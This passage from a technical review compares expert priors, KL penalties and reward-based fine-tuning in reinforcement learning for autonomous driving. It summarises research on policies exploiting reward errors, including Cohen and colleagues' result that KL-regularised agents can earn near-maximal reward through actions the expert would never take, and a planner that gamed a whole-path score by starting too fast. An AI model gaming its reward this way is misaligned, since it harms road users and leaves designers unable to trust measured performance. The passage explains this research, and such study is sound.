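The ensemble helped most in the harder tasks, although its 12-point lead over a single network in the roundabout is only six drives out of 50. A poor prior seems to limit what the policy can learn. With 10 human drives instead of 40, success fell to 70% in the conservative left turn and 60% in the roundabout, both below the result for the reward alone. Even the best success rate, 96%, reflects two failures in 50 drives, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

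In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the expert is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller. It chooses the car's acceleration for a few steps when the learner's uncertainty about its own driving is high compared with recent values. Training gives no special reward for the expert's actions, because the researchers assume that the expert may be flawed and want the policy to be able to surpass it.

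Letting the expert advise for up to 50% of training raised the success rate at junctions without traffic lights from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. When the expert could advise for up to 75% of training, success fell to 64% and 47%, lower than with no advice. The researchers attribute this drop to excessive reliance on the expert.

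### The case for staying close

Those who favour staying close to the expert reply that a reward can be wrong too. Waymo's reward is highest, at 0, for a car that stops a metre clear of everything, which may help explain why the policy trained on the reward alone covered only 71% of the human's distance. In one scene, that policy slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Huang and colleagues' reward-only policy learned acceptably only after they added a small bonus for speed, and it then rushed through the junction and forced other cars to yield.

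Departing from the expert's behavior also removes the basis of the guarantee. If the new policy differs from the expert in 10% of steps, the discrepancy term in the earlier example rises from 0.0006 to 0.6. The bound then allows a failure rate up to 60 percentage points above the expert's, even if the policy is actually much safer. To show that it is safer, the designers need other evidence, from driving trials or from a proof that doesn't depend on the expert.

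A penalty for leaving the expert measures only the distance from a learned copy of the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this matters because, in an unfamiliar situation, a careful copy can't rule out actions that the expert would never take. Suppose a human would never swerve onto the pavement in some situation, but the copy gives this a probability of 1%. A policy that always swerves there has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the copy for that decision. With α = 0.002, the penalty is 0.009, so a reward error of just 0.01 in favour of swerving would outweigh it.

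Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised Bayesian copy of the expert. After an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL distance of the copy. That distance depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, not on how safely the expert behaves. More training data helps only extremely slowly. Their experiment used a language model, so the result's importance for driving is untested, though they note that cars constantly meet unprecedented road conditions.

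The argument applies directly to the expert prior of Huang and colleagues. The prior constrains the policy least where demonstrations are lacking, so an error in the reward can do the most damage there. A tighter prior would hold the policy close to a mean that the data don't support. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma for reinforcement learning in general, in which staying close to a poor reference policy limits performance, while relaxing the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitation policy designed to request help when it is uncertain. It has formal bounds, but computing it exactly takes too much computation, and they have not tested it.

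### Combined methods in 2025 and 2026

Imitation alone is still competitive. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) calls it the mainstream solution in industry and reports state-of-the-art closed-loop results on nuPlan from a better way to train imitation planners. Much recent work still adds a reward. *SimWAM* (2026) argues that imitation confines a policy to demonstrated behaviour and reflects driving quality only indirectly, so it applies a reward directly to the part of its model that generates paths. Most such systems train by imitation first and then with the reward, but *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) proposes doing both in parallel.

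A reward added after imitation can make driving worse. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle, first by imitating human drives and then by rewarding a high driving score for each planned path. The open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed loop the success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and the collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

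The reward scored the whole planned path, but the car follows only the beginning before it plans again. A plan that starts slightly too fast and slows down later can still score well. If the car drives only the fast part of each plan, the extra speed builds up. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the planner's own speed and position carry over from one plan to the next during training, while the camera images stayed as recorded. They scored the resulting drive and multiplied the score by

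$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{hum}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{hum}}$ is 1 if the drive is safe and the speed change at the start of the plan is within 1 metre per second of the range seen in human driving. It falls to 0 as the speed change goes from 1 to 2 metres per second outside that range. Any drive with an at-fault collision or a road departure also gets 0. If α were 0.5, a safe plan whose speed change was 1.5 metres per second outside the human range would keep 75% of its score.

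With this method, the success rate rose to 95.2%. The human data limit one quantity that the reward had handled badly, and the planner can differ from the human in other ways. But the planner still failed in about one of every 21 test runs. Those runs took place in video generated by a learned model of the surroundings, and the whole benchmark comes from 13.2 km of downtown driving.
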